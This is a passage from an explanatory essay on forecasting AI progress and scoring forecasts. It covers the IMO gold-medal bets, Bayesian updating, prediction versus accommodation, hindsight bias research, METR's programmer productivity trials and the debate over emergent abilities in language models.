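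Christiano wrote that he and Yudkowsky had looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that Christiano could make surprising predictions too, but had found no clean case that would resolve in time. He added that the Olympiad question hardly bore on extrapolating trends, since theorem-proving had almost no trend to extrapolate, or on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had invested in theorem-proving. Their views on the main subject of their argument were therefore both compatible with an AI winning gold or failing to, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

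A commenter on Christiano's post thought that a factor of 2 was far too strong for an observer, and would have raised Yudkowsky's weight by a factor of about 1.05 after a gold. Neither man had spent much time on the question, and observers already had other evidence about both of them. Christiano agreed, and moved his original advice about doubling the weight to a footnote. A simple calculation gives a figure close to the commenter's. If an observer thinks there is one chance in ten that the two forecasts follow from the two men's wider pictures of AI, and that otherwise both pictures imply 12%, then gold has a probability of 12.4% under Yudkowsky's picture and 11.6% under Christiano's. The ratio is 1.07, so a gold that favors Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of 2 is only slight evidence for his wider picture.

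Another commenter had given gold a 30% chance, based on what he called just an intuition that it would be easier than most people thought. By the same arithmetic, he gained 1.9 bits on Christiano and 0.9 on Yudkowsky. So although Yudkowsky did better than Christiano, the result was also evidence against Yudkowsky and in favour of people who had expected it more strongly. Entrants in a large forecasting tournament had also given Olympiad gold low odds.

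The wording of the event also affects the number of bits. Yudkowsky's prediction was about the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before the contest. In a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market where people bet play money, Christiano set out detailed rules before the 2025 contest. He required complete solutions, with no partial credit, and ruled out making a hundred attempts and reporting the best. He said he would have given about 10% if companies could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year. Compared with Yudkowsky's 16%, a gold would then have provided 0.7 bits of evidence.

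### The hardest problem

Christiano had made a second forecast, which he held more firmly. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the four Olympiads. He counted problem 6 as the hardest unless it was geometry, or unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In those cases he counted problem 3.

That last exception applied in 2024, because problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. The rule Christiano had published more than two years earlier therefore made problem 3 the hardest. Google DeepMind's systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems that year, enough for a silver medal, including problem 6 but not problem 3. They also exceeded his time limit. Simon Willison quotes DeepMind's account, in which people first translated the problems into formal language by hand and some solutions took up to three days.

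In 2025, problem 6 was combinatorics and problem 3 was number theory, so the usual rule applied. Google's and OpenAI's models both solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6. Christiano was therefore wrong about gold but right about the hardest problem, which is why Mowshowitz, in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025), described the outcome of the bet as not very clear-cut.

Christiano was right that the hardest problem would go unsolved, but he thought this 96% likely, so it improves his score only slightly on its own. It is better to score both forecasters on the whole outcome, a gold with the hardest problem unsolved. Christiano's two figures imply that he gave this between 4% and 8%, depending on how often he thought an AI that solved the hardest problem would also win gold. Yudkowsky never gave a figure for the hardest problem, so his probability for the whole outcome could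 have been anything up to 16%. If it was 12%, he gained between 0.6 and 1.6 bits on Christiano. If he thought that an AI good enough for gold would nearly always solve the hardest problem too, he may have given the actual outcome only 2%, and Christiano scored better. The score of one bit is correct for the question they both answered, but it leaves out Christiano's more accurate forecast, the one about the hardest problem.

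### Updates written down beforehand

Christiano also wrote down how an AI winning gold would change his other forecasts, which few forecasters do (Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, is one exception). At the time, he gave a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. After a gold, he expected to raise this to "40% or something like that". He would also raise his probability of a hard takeoff, an abrupt rise to very powerful AI, from 30% to 50%.

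Conditional updates like these have to satisfy a rule called conservation of expected evidence. Let T be transformative AI by 2040 and G a gold medal. The probability of T is the sum of the two ways it can come about:

P(T) = P(G) × P(T | G) + P(no G) × P(T | no G)

So today's probability must equal the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is. A forecaster who expects the news to raise her probability on average ought to have raised it already. With Christiano's numbers,

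25% = 0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × P(T | no G)

and P(T | no G) comes to 23.7%. If 2025 had ended without a gold, he should have lowered his figure by 1.3 percentage points. The same calculation for hard takeoff gives a fall from 30% to 28.3%. Falls this small are easy to neglect, and a forecaster who makes the dramatic upward updates but skips the small downward ones will drift upwards over the years without good reason. A sceptic can make the opposite mistake, by lowering her estimate a little after every failed prediction of a breakthrough and then explaining away the breakthrough when it comes.

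Christiano's update also shows how strongly he linked an early gold medal to transformative AI. Moving from 25% to 40% changes the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, a likelihood ratio of 2. He therefore thought an early gold was twice as likely in a world that would get transformative AI by 2040 (12.8%) as in one that wouldn't (6.4%). Someone who thinks Olympiad problems have nothing to do with the skills that transform an economy would use a ratio near 1 and barely change their forecast.

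In his post, he tied the 40% to an AI winning gold, which he gave an 8% chance. He added that if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, his update would be "somewhat more limited but in the same direction". That is what happened, so by his own statement he should have ended up a little below 40%. This qualification barely changes P(T | no G), his probability if no AI won gold. If half of his 8% covered the more limited kind of gold, and that kind would have taken him only to 35%, P(T | no G) is 23.9% instead of 23.7%.

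Christiano also wrote in the post that a bronze or silver medal would trigger none of these updates, which is harder to square with the rule. Silver came in 2024, with another Olympiad still to go, and made a gold in 2025 look much more likely. If gold would raise his probability of transformative AI, news that makes gold more likely should raise it too. His statement does make sense as a judgment at the end of 2025, since he had expected lower medals to be considerably more likely than gold.

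### Whether the 2025 medals were news

Three weeks after the announcements, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that people who had followed AI mathematics closely should hardly change their minds. The article relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. On his scale, 5 is very easy for an Olympiad problem and 50 is what he calls brutal. The models solved the five problems rated 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, but not the sixth, which was rated 50. Only one earlier Olympiad since 2000 had included five problems rated 25 or lower.

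AI systems had already solved problems at least as hard as those five. AlphaProof solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, and in May 2025 Google announced that a version of its Gemini model had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad. Even publicly available models did fairly well on the 2025 problems, with Gemini 2.5 Pro solving the one rated 25 in the best of four attempts.

The problems' difficulty ratings made it hard to distinguish different levels of progress. Suppose one view is that the new models could solve problems rated up to about 30, and another is that they could solve problems rated up to 45. Under both views, the models should solve five problems and fail on the sixth. If that outcome has a 90% probability under each view, the likelihood ratio is 1. If the sixth problem had been rated 40, the probability of solving it might have been 10% under the first view and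 80% under the second, so a solution would have provided 3 bits of evidence for the second view. Epoch AI concluded that the failure on problem 6 ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

The article concedes that anyone who hadn't known that AI could solve easy and medium Olympiad problems should certainly update. It also grants that the models had shown a new degree of reliability, since each had a single submission and wrote five proofs without a logical gap.

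The argument is strong, but it doesn't fully fit what its author, Greg Burnham, wrote before the contest. In his preview, Burnham gave a 5% chance that a large language model would either produce a creative solution or solve problem 3 or problem 6, and he wrote that solving either problem would be at least a leap forward in writing proofs. Both companies' models then solved problem 3. Taken literally, the preview implies that a 5% event happened and the leap took place, yet the August article describes the progress as incremental.

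Burnham's defence would be that problem 3 was abnormally easy. A commenter on *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025) estimated from past ratings that there was only an 8% chance of such an easy problem 3. Suppose Burnham had thought a model would solve a problem that easy 60% of the time. Multiplying the two gives 4.8%, nearly all of his 5%. Of the 4.3 bits of surprise, about 3.6 would then come from the choice of problems and only 0.7 from the models' success in solving them. This reading is reasonable, and Burnham had warned in advance that medals were a fickle metric and that everything would depend on the particular problems. But he hadn't split his 5% this way beforehand, so readers have to take the split on trust. He was also less calm in his first reaction to the result, writing that he hadn't expected language models to improve at proofs so soon.

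When one commenter on the OpenAI announcement called the result "not an update for anyone paying attention", another replied that believing something will happen eventually is different from expecting it this year, from this company. He pointed out that the Manifold market had stood at about 40% just before the news. The first commenter granted that many people hadn't expected the result within months, but said his view of AI didn't depend on the date. His position is consistent, because if he was sure that existing methods could reach gold sooner or later, he could learn something about companies' priorities from an earlier date, but little about the limits of the methods.

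Even if Epoch AI is right about July 2025, it doesn't follow that a forecaster who started at 8% in 2022 should have changed her mind only a little. She should have done so in instalments, as the earlier results arrived. Suppose she began with Christiano's numbers and then simply adopted the market's probability of gold, which at one point was about 85% and fell during 2025 as the contest approached without further news. Suppose also that the news mattered for transformative AI only by making gold more or less likely. Her probability for transformative AI by 2040 should then have been 23.7% plus 16.3 points multiplied by the probability of gold:

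| Moment | Probability of gold | Transformative AI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 8% | 25.0% |
| Market at about its high | 85% | 37.6% |
| Just before the announcements | 40% | 30.2% |
| After the announcements | 100% | 40.0% |

She ends at 40% in every case. If she had ignored everything in between, she would have to move the full 15 points in July 2025. If she had followed the market, she would have to move about 10, and if the market had stayed at its high, only 2 or 3. People who disagree about whether the medals were news therefore mostly disagree about who had already updated. A forecaster may fail to update at all, by saying that the medals were no surprise when she never made the earlier updates either. Or she may update too much, first on AlphaProof, then on the US olympiad, and then again in full on the gold, counting the same underlying ability three times.

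Forecasts of when an AI would win Olympiad gold changed unevenly. The median predictions Mowshowitz quotes went from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later, then to 2028 in 2023 and 2026 in 2024, so most of the change came three years before the medals. Christiano had also noticed part of the change before the contest. In his comment on the Manifold market, he wrote that public progress in mathematics over four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. An 8% forecast roughly means that gold requires progress beyond the 92nd percentile, so the progress he had already seen was close to that threshold.

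### Level, rate and model

A forecaster who updates on a surprising result has to decide what to change. An unexpectedly high score may mean that AI was already more capable than she thought, that it is improving faster than she thought, or that she is using the wrong kind of model to predict progress, and these explanations lead to very different forecasts.

Suppose the longest time horizon is 4 hours and has been doubling twice a year. Nora, the forecaster from the earlier examples, expects it to reach 16 hours in a year, but it reaches 64.

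| Explanation | What Nora changes | Her forecast for the following year |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Earlier tests put horizons four times too low, and growth is still two doublings a year | 256 hours |
| Rate | Growth has risen to four doublings a year and will stay there | 1,024 hours |
| Model | Growth is itself speeding up, from two doublings to four and then eight | 16,384 hours |

Suppose that beforehand she gave 70% to her old picture being right, 12% to the level being wrong, 12% to the rate and 6% to the model. A result near 64 hours had a 2% chance if her old picture was right and a 25% chance under each of the other explanations. After the result, her old picture falls to about 16%, the level and rate explanations rise to 34% each, and the model explanation rises to 17%. She now has very good reason to think that something was wrong. But the result was equally likely whether the rate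 was faster than she thought or was accelerating, as in the model explanation, so the odds between those two are still two to one. Anyone who cites the result as proof of acceleration rather than a faster rate is relying on her starting odds.

She needs other evidence to tell them apart, and she may be able to get some of it without waiting a year. If the level was wrong, retesting last year's model with better tools should give about 16 hours instead of 4. Epoch AI mentions a result of this kind for the Olympiad. A UCLA professor claimed to have got all five solutions out of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was released before the contest, by changing only the software around it. Nobody had independently verified this, but if it's correct, part of the apparent jump in July was ability that people had failed to draw out earlier.

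Forecasters can also overestimate how much ability a surprising result shows. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts that its writer was "really freaked out" when OpenAI announced o3's 25% on FrontierMath. The benchmark's lead mathematician told him he was shocked too, and expected o3 to win an Olympiad gold easily. A smaller public model, o3-mini, later got 20% with eight tries at each problem and 32% with a programming tool. People could try this model and see its limits. The writer concluded that he and others had over-updated, because a model needs much less ability to score 25% than they had assumed.

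Comparing Google's 2024 and 2025 results at the International Mathematical Olympiad is more useful for judging the rate of progress than either result alone. Google's score rose from 28 to 35 out of 42. In 2024, people translated the problems into a formal language by hand, and the computing took up to three days. In 2025, the system worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. The scores alone therefore understate the change, but two contests with such different problems are a poor basis for estimating a growth rate.

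The strongest reason for forecasters to change their model of AI progress is how the companies won gold. Christiano had thought that if an AI did win gold, it might well be a more traditional theorem-proving program in a year with favourable problems, and that a language model was very unlikely to solve hard, unusual combinatorics problems. The winners were general-purpose language models, although they failed on the hard combinatorics problem. Burnham had also given AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, but thought the most likely good result for a language model was solving three problems. OpenAI said its model used new general techniques for tasks where answers are hard to check. If so, its gold is evidence of progress well outside mathematics. Mowshowitz considered the method much more important than the medal.

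A sceptical commenter on the announcement replied that a machine can in principle check a proof, however long it takes a person to read, so a technique that works only on checkable tasks would also have won gold. By his reasoning, the medal was about equally likely whether the technique was general or narrow (a likelihood ratio near 1). Performance on tasks where no such check exists would distinguish the two.

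Nora can also keep her trend line and admit that results vary more around it than she had assumed. Christiano planned for this as well, writing that a gold would be general evidence that his error bars were too narrow. If her forecast was a bell curve with a standard deviation of one doubling, a result two or more doublings above her median had a 2.3% chance. With a standard deviation of two doublings, it had a 16% chance, so the result favours the wider curve by a factor of 7. But the wider curve makes her forecast much vaguer, with an 80% range that runs from about a sixth of her median to six times it.

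## Why a forecast must be written down: arguments and experiments

The likelihood ratio depends only on the probabilities that two views gave to a result, not on when they were written down. If Nora sees a test score and then correctly works out what probability her view of AI had implied, she will update exactly as she would have if she had written that probability down a year earlier. But people who already know a result often get the probability wrong. Philosophers have argued since the 1840s about whether an advance prediction has any value beyond guarding against such mistakes, and psychologists have measured how much people misremember their own forecasts.

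### Prediction and accommodation

A theory accommodates a fact if its author used the fact to build the theory, and predicts the fact if she didn't. Predictivism is the view that a fact supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, lists Leibniz, Huygens and Peirce among its supporters. Another supporter, William Whewell, thought that a theory that predicted a surprising result had to be true, because it could not have done so by chance.

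John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only the "ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary" and tried to explain why people believe in it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes. He argued that someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason for it, while someone who builds one to fit the data may not. The extra reason makes the first hypothesis stronger, so a guess made without one gains nothing by coming early. On this account, two forecasters with the same reasons and data deserve the same trust, whichever spoke first.

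Building a hypothesis from the data can be perfectly safe. The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives the example of calculating a class's average test score from the students' scores. The scores support that average about as strongly as possible, even though nobody predicted it.

Patrick Maher's best-known argument for predictivism is about coin tosses. One person watches 99 tosses, recites the results, and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another person names the same 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Both have made the same claim about the last toss, but most people would trust the second person far more, because the first had already seen the 99 results he recited. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so even an observer who had put the odds against anyone foreseeing coin tosses at a trillion to one should now conclude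 that the second person can.

Maher's example is about how reliable the two people's methods are. John Worrall argues in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that Maher found no scientifically significant way that the order of theory and evidence matters in itself. Marc Lange changed the example to make a similar point. If the 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails, the person who watched them is about as believable on the hundredth toss as the person who predicted them, because everyone can see the pattern. So observers learn most from an advance prediction when they can't inspect the reasoning behind it.

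### Fitting the noise

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting, which means mistaking random errors in the data for a real pattern. In their example, a scientist named Penny Predictor forms her theory from the early data and predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator forms hers after seeing all the data.

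Suppose the longest time horizon of any AI model starts at one hour and doubles every six months, but each measurement has a small error. The table gives time horizons in doublings above one hour, so 3 means eight hours. Penny fits the best straight line to the first four measurements. Annie waits for the fifth, then fits a curve with five adjustable numbers, enough to pass exactly through all five points.

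| Half-year | True value | Measured value | Penny's line | Annie's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.05 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.3 | 1.95 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.7 | 2.85 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.2 | 3.75 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 5 | not yet measured | 4.65 | 13.2 |

Penny's line forecasts the sixth half-year far better than Annie's curve, even though the line misses every past point and the curve fits them all perfectly. The true horizon is 32 hours. Penny's line gives 25 hours, and Annie's curve gives about 9,400, which is nearly five years of full-time work. Annie's curve bends to follow each small error, and the bends grow enormously beyond the data.

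If Annie had used the same method one step earlier, drawing a curve through the first four points, she would have forecast a horizon of one hour for the fifth. The measured horizon was 18 hours, so having to commit to a forecast in advance would have shown her that the method was unreliable as soon as the fifth measurement came in.

Annie's mistake is also visible without any dates, to anyone who can see both formulas. Hitchcock and Sober use a score devised by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a type of curve will predict new data:

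score = ln P(data | best-fitting curve of that type) − number of adjustable parameters

If the typical measurement error is 0.3 doublings, the best straight line through all five points scores −3.6 and Annie's type of curve scores −5, leaving out a constant that is the same for both. The line scores higher because it has two adjustable parameters instead of five, which outweighs its slightly worse fit. The estimate is rough with only five measurements, but it doesn't depend on who proposed what first. Hitchcock and Sober accept that when observers can compare the scores directly, the history of the two theories adds nothing. The history helps when observers don't know which theories the scientists proposed or how they arrived at them, because Penny's success is then evidence that she didn't overfit.

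For most opinions about AI progress, nobody can count how many exceptions a forecaster would be willing to add. She may believe, for example, that progress is fast except in messy tasks, or slow except where answers are easy to check. Her record of advance predictions is the best substitute for that count.

Searching data for a pattern carries a similar risk. Mayo discusses a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits. It found several strong correlations, but with so many comparisons, some correlations were likely to appear by chance. A commentator who checks twenty unrelated benchmarks for a capability jump, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent jump even if nothing has changed. If she names one benchmark beforehand and checks only that one, the chance is 5%.

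Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, argues that fitting a theory to existing data is safer than prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, part of his case is that data are less likely to have been manipulated or invented if scientists already had them when they developed the theory. A scientist whose reputation depends on a prediction has a motive to see it come true. The same concern applies to AI companies, which sometimes predict what their models will do and then run the tests themselves, but the remedy is to have someone else run the tests.

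### What people remember having expected

Even a forecaster with a sound method needs to know what she had expected, and hindsight bias interferes with that. The classic experiments are in Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper. The essay *Hindsight bias* describes one of the cases, a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. Five groups of students read the same account. Experimenters told four of the groups how the conflict had ended, giving each a different outcome, and told the fifth nothing. Fischhoff found that people who were told an outcome judged it to have been more likely, whether or not the report was true. The students were largely unaware of the effect. In a further experiment, he asked people who knew an outcome to answer as if they didn't, but their answers were closer to those of other people who knew it than to those of people who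 didn't.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three later attempts to repeat these experiments. In 2021, Chen and colleagues successfully repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore what they know, with 890 participants. The other two attempts failed, and Seda and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the original was hard to replicate.

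Someone who has seen an event happen can be right to raise her estimate of how likely it was. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Someone draws two of each, putting every ball back, and then draws another blue. A person who began with no idea of the mix should put the probability of blue at 50% before the fifth draw and at 57% after it, because the urn probably holds somewhat more blue balls than red. She would be wrong to say that she had put it at 57% all along.

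Fischhoff and Beyth tested for that mistake by asking people to recall their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's trips to China in early 1972 and the Soviet Union that May, they asked students at two Israeli universities for the probability of each of fifteen possible outcomes of a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, or the Americans and Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme. They didn't mention a second questionnaire. Between two weeks and about eight months later, they asked the students to recall those probabilities, or to reconstruct them if they had forgotten, and then to mark which events they thought had happened. In all, 116 students answered both questionnaires.

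About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. This was true of 67% of students who had made their forecasts two weeks earlier and 84% of those who had made them at least three months earlier, although chance could just about explain the difference. The bias was much weaker for events the students believed had not happened. For these, 57% tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had, which is hard to distinguish from chance, and in one class most students tended to remember giving higher ones.

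The size of the shift matters for anyone who wants to measure surprise. Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the typical remembered probability for events that students believed had happened:

remembered probability = 54% + 0.37 × original probability

By this line, a student who had given an event 20% would remember giving it about 61%. Her surprisal should have been 2.3 bits, but from memory she would calculate 0.7. Some of the points behind the line come from five or fewer answers. Some of the shift may also be ordinary forgetting. If a student gave 20% to something that nearly everyone else thought likely, and later reconstructed her answer from what she had known at the time, she would probably arrive at a higher number whether or not the event had happened. But such forgetting should lower about as many estimates as it raises, so it can't easily explain why three students in four tended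 to err in the same direction.

As a result, the students remembered the events as less surprising than their original forecasts implied. They believed that 10% of the events they had originally rated at 0% had happened. Judging by the probabilities they remembered, very few events below 30% had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth describe how this could stop a person from learning. Suppose she gives an event 30%, it happens, and she remembers having said 50%. She decides to prepare better for events she rates at 50%, so she is unprepared again when the next event she rates at 30% happens.

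Stating a number beforehand didn't seem to make people's memories less biased. The researchers also asked 64 students who had made no forecasts about China what they would have predicted, and compared their answers with the typical forecasts of those who had. The answers showed roughly the same bias as the forecasters' memories. The comparison is crude, since nobody knows what these students would really have predicted, but it suggests that a forecaster gains little from settling on a forecast privately unless she keeps a record she can look up.

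These experiments can't show how badly professional forecasters misremember their views about AI. The participants were students answering questions about diplomacy, and the longest gap was about eight months. A professional may remember a prediction better because she has defended it in public, or worse because AI forecasts often run for five or ten years and she will have revised them many times. The experiments also didn't compare people who kept records with people who didn't, so they don't show how much keeping a record improves later forecasts.

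### Forecasts collected before a trial

METR ran an experiment that recorded forecasts about AI's effect on programming speed before anyone knew the results. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large, widely used open-source projects. Each programmer listed real tasks from a project, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose which tasks the programmer could use AI on. The programmers completed 246 tasks. When allowed to use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

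The researchers also described the study in detail to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and asked them to predict the result.

| Who estimated, and when | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists, beforehand | 39% shorter |
| Machine-learning experts, beforehand | 38% shorter |
| The programmers, beforehand | 24% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |
| The programmers, afterwards | 20% shorter |

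All three groups were wrong about the direction of the effect. The measured result has a 95% confidence interval from 2% longer to 39% longer, so it contradicts the forecasts more clearly than it establishes a slowdown. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the likelihood ratio between a true slowdown of 19% and no effect at all is about 11. Between a 19% slowdown and the 24% saving that the programmers expected, it runs into the millions. (That number relies on the far tail of the bell curve, so nobody should take it literally.)

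Without the forecasts, many readers would probably have found the result obvious. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. For example, the programmers knew their own code extremely well, the projects were large and old, and the AI's code often needed fixing. The experts had read about the programmers and their projects and still predicted large savings, but someone who reads these explanations afterward can easily think that AI was never likely to help. Becker and colleagues warn against relying too much on any single explanation, because they tested so many with so little data.

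The programmers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they thought it had saved 20%. Nobody had told them the result, so this is a different problem from hindsight bias. If METR had relied on the programmers' impressions, their forecast would have looked nearly right. A written forecast is therefore of little use if it is checked only against the forecaster's own experience.

They were better at judging individual tasks. The correlation between predicted and actual times was about 0.6, both with AI and without it. On tasks where they had expected AI to save a third of the time or more, it did not slow them down. Their estimates therefore contained information about where AI would help more, even though they misjudged its average effect.

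METR asked the experts for a single number each, with no range, so their surprisal can't be calculated. The method of payment also slightly distorted the answers, as Becker and colleagues acknowledge. Experts predicted the ratio of time without AI to time with it, and most could earn

$50 × (1 − (true ratio − predicted ratio)²)

but never less than zero. Because of that floor, the rule isn't proper. Suppose an expert thinks there is an 80% chance that the ratio will be 1.2 and a 20% chance that it will be 3. Her average is 1.56, but if she reports 1.56 she can expect about $35, and if she reports 1.2 she can expect $40. She loses nothing by ignoring the extreme possibility, because she would be paid nothing in that case under either answer. This could have moved some forecasts towards the likeliest outcome, but it wouldn't have led an expert who expected a slowdown to predict a large saving.

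### When the experiment stops working

METR began a second trial in August 2025, using newer AI tools, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that the returning programmers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result clearly differs from zero. METR writes the first as "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown. That may be why *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming tools, describes the original group's result as essentially unchanged from the first trial.

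METR considers its new data only very weak evidence about how much AI helps, because programmers had become reluctant to work without it. More of them refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trial therefore lost the people and tasks that AI probably helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse. Some programmers now ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while waiting for one, so they could no longer say how long a single task had taken. METR thinks the true time savings are probably larger than its estimates.

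The programmers' forecasts before each task can still be useful here. The blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If programmers withheld even more promising tasks from the experiment, as many said they did, the average would understate the benefit, as METR suspects.

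Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated the effect without an experiment. He started with Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Under several standard economic models, he estimated that AI coding tools had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. His estimate also concerns different people and newer tools than the 2025 trial, so both could be correct.

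METR is considering six ways forward. It could run shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay, or give everyone the same fixed tasks. It could assign each programmer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it, which would stop people from holding back tasks, but even more of them would probably refuse to join. It might also rely more on records of how programmers use AI, on carefully chosen survey questions, or on tests of AI agents working alone.

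Any of these changes would make it hard to score a forecast of METR's next result. Suppose a forecaster predicted in July 2025 that AI would save experienced programmers 15% of their time by early 2026. The result for the ten returning programmers is close to her number, the result for the 47 new ones is well below it, and METR believes both are probably too low. She could choose whichever interpretation suited her, unless her resolution criteria specified which group counted and what to do if the trial broke down.

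## Benchmark and trend studies: jumps in ability and jumps in the measure

METR's second trial became a poor measure because programmers changed how they worked. Benchmarks can mislead forecasters in other ways. Scores can jump even when the models are improving steadily, and maintainers can change or abandon a benchmark before a forecast falls due.

### How a steady gain can look like a jump

Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right to complete it. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p²⁰.

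| Model | Accuracy per step | Steps right, on average | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 16 | 1.2% |
| Second | 85% | 17 | 3.9% |
| Third | 90% | 18 | 12.2% |
| Fourth | 95% | 19 | 35.8% |
| Fifth | 99% | 19.8 | 81.8% |

A forecaster who has tested the first two models and extends their task completion rates in a straight line will expect the fourth model to complete about 9% of tasks. When it completes 36%, she will think she has seen a capability jump. If she extends the accuracy per step instead, she will expect the fourth model to get 95% of steps right and therefore complete 36% of tasks.

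A small benchmark makes the jump look even sharper. On a test of 50 such tasks, the first model will score zero more than half the time, so a reader may conclude that it can't do the work at all.

Real tasks don't follow the formula exactly. Some steps are much harder than others, and a model that corrects its own mistakes will have a higher success rate than p²⁰.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

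*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reported that language models were predictable in general but not in detail, much as the weather is easier to predict for a season than for a single day. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls along a smooth curve as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Yet some abilities appeared abruptly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, compared with 8% for the version with 13 billion and 80% for the version with 175 billion.

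A few months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

One of their cases shows that flat scores on a benchmark don't prove a method has reached its limit. On Word in Context, a test of understanding what words mean, even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason and proposed trying a different one. Google's PaLM later beat guessing without such a redesign, using about eight times as much computing power.

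In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from researchers' choice of score. A language model writes in tokens, short pieces of text such as a word or a digit. If the probability p of getting each token right rises smoothly, the probability of getting an answer of L tokens exactly right is about p to the power L, as in the 20-step example. If researchers instead count the wrong tokens, the expected number is about L(1 − p), which falls smoothly.

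This explains much of GPT-3's leap in addition. The models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80% on three-digit sums. If each sum needs three correct digits, they got about 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. The first increase in size is about one doubling and the second is nearly four, so accuracy per digit rose by roughly 19 points per doubling and then by 13, which doesn't look like a jump.

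Schaeffer and his co-authors tested their explanation on models from the GPT-3 family. When they gave partial credit for the same answers to multiplication and addition problems, the jumps became steady gains. With the original strict scoring and more test problems, even the small models did better than chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent appeared under two of its 39 scoring methods. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. Under the second, a model whose probability for the right answer rises from 49% to 51% on a two-option question goes from wrong to right. When they rescored one family of models with the Brier score, its jumps on these tasks disappeared.

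Wei and colleagues had considered part of this explanation, exact-match scoring, but called it incomplete because abilities also emerged on tasks where the model only has to choose a category. The point about ranking options partly answers that objection. They had also found that the loss on six tasks was improving while scores were still near chance, but they couldn't use the loss to predict how large a model would have to be before its scores rose sharply.

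That problem matters more to a forecaster than whether the abilities count as emergent. A smooth measure found after a jump helps her only if she could have used it beforehand. People also often care about the abrupt measure, since a payroll program that gets 19 of 20 steps right will still pay someone the wrong amount.

Some jumps may also be real. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that smoother scoring removes some jumps but not all. For example, researchers can train the same design several times from different random starting points and get two distinct groups of models, one with the ability and one without.

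### Predicting a model's scores before training it

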